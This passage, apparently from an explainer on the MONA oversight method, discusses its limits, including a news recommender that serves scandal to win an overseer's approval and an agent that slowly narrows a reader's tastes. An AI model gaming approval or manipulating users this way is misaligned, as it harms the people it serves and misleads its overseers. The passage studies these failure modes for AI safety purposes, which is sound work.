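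The method's main drawback is that the agent can't learn a good long-term plan from its eventual success. If the overseer doesn't recognize the value of an unusual first step, the agent has no reason to take it, even if it would have learned through ordinary training that the step works. MONA may therefore perform worse on tasks where people are poor at judging intermediate steps. The experiments were also small. The two with language models had only two steps each, and the longer one took place in a gridworld.

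MONA also depends on what the overseer wants. Suppose the news site's managers base their approval of an article on the clicks they expect it to bring over the next 100 days. Ten days of scandal bring 270 extra clicks in the following 90 days, or 27 for each day of scandal. The recommender would then serve scandal for the approval alone, even though it never plans past the current day.

Small changes can accumulate under MONA too. An overseer who judges each day's articles separately may find each selection harmless, while the reader's tastes narrow by one point a day. The agent isn't trying to produce the final result, but neither its reward nor the overseer's approval gives it a reason to stop. To prevent this, the overseer has to consider how far the reader's tastes have moved from the original baseline when deciding whether to approve the next step.
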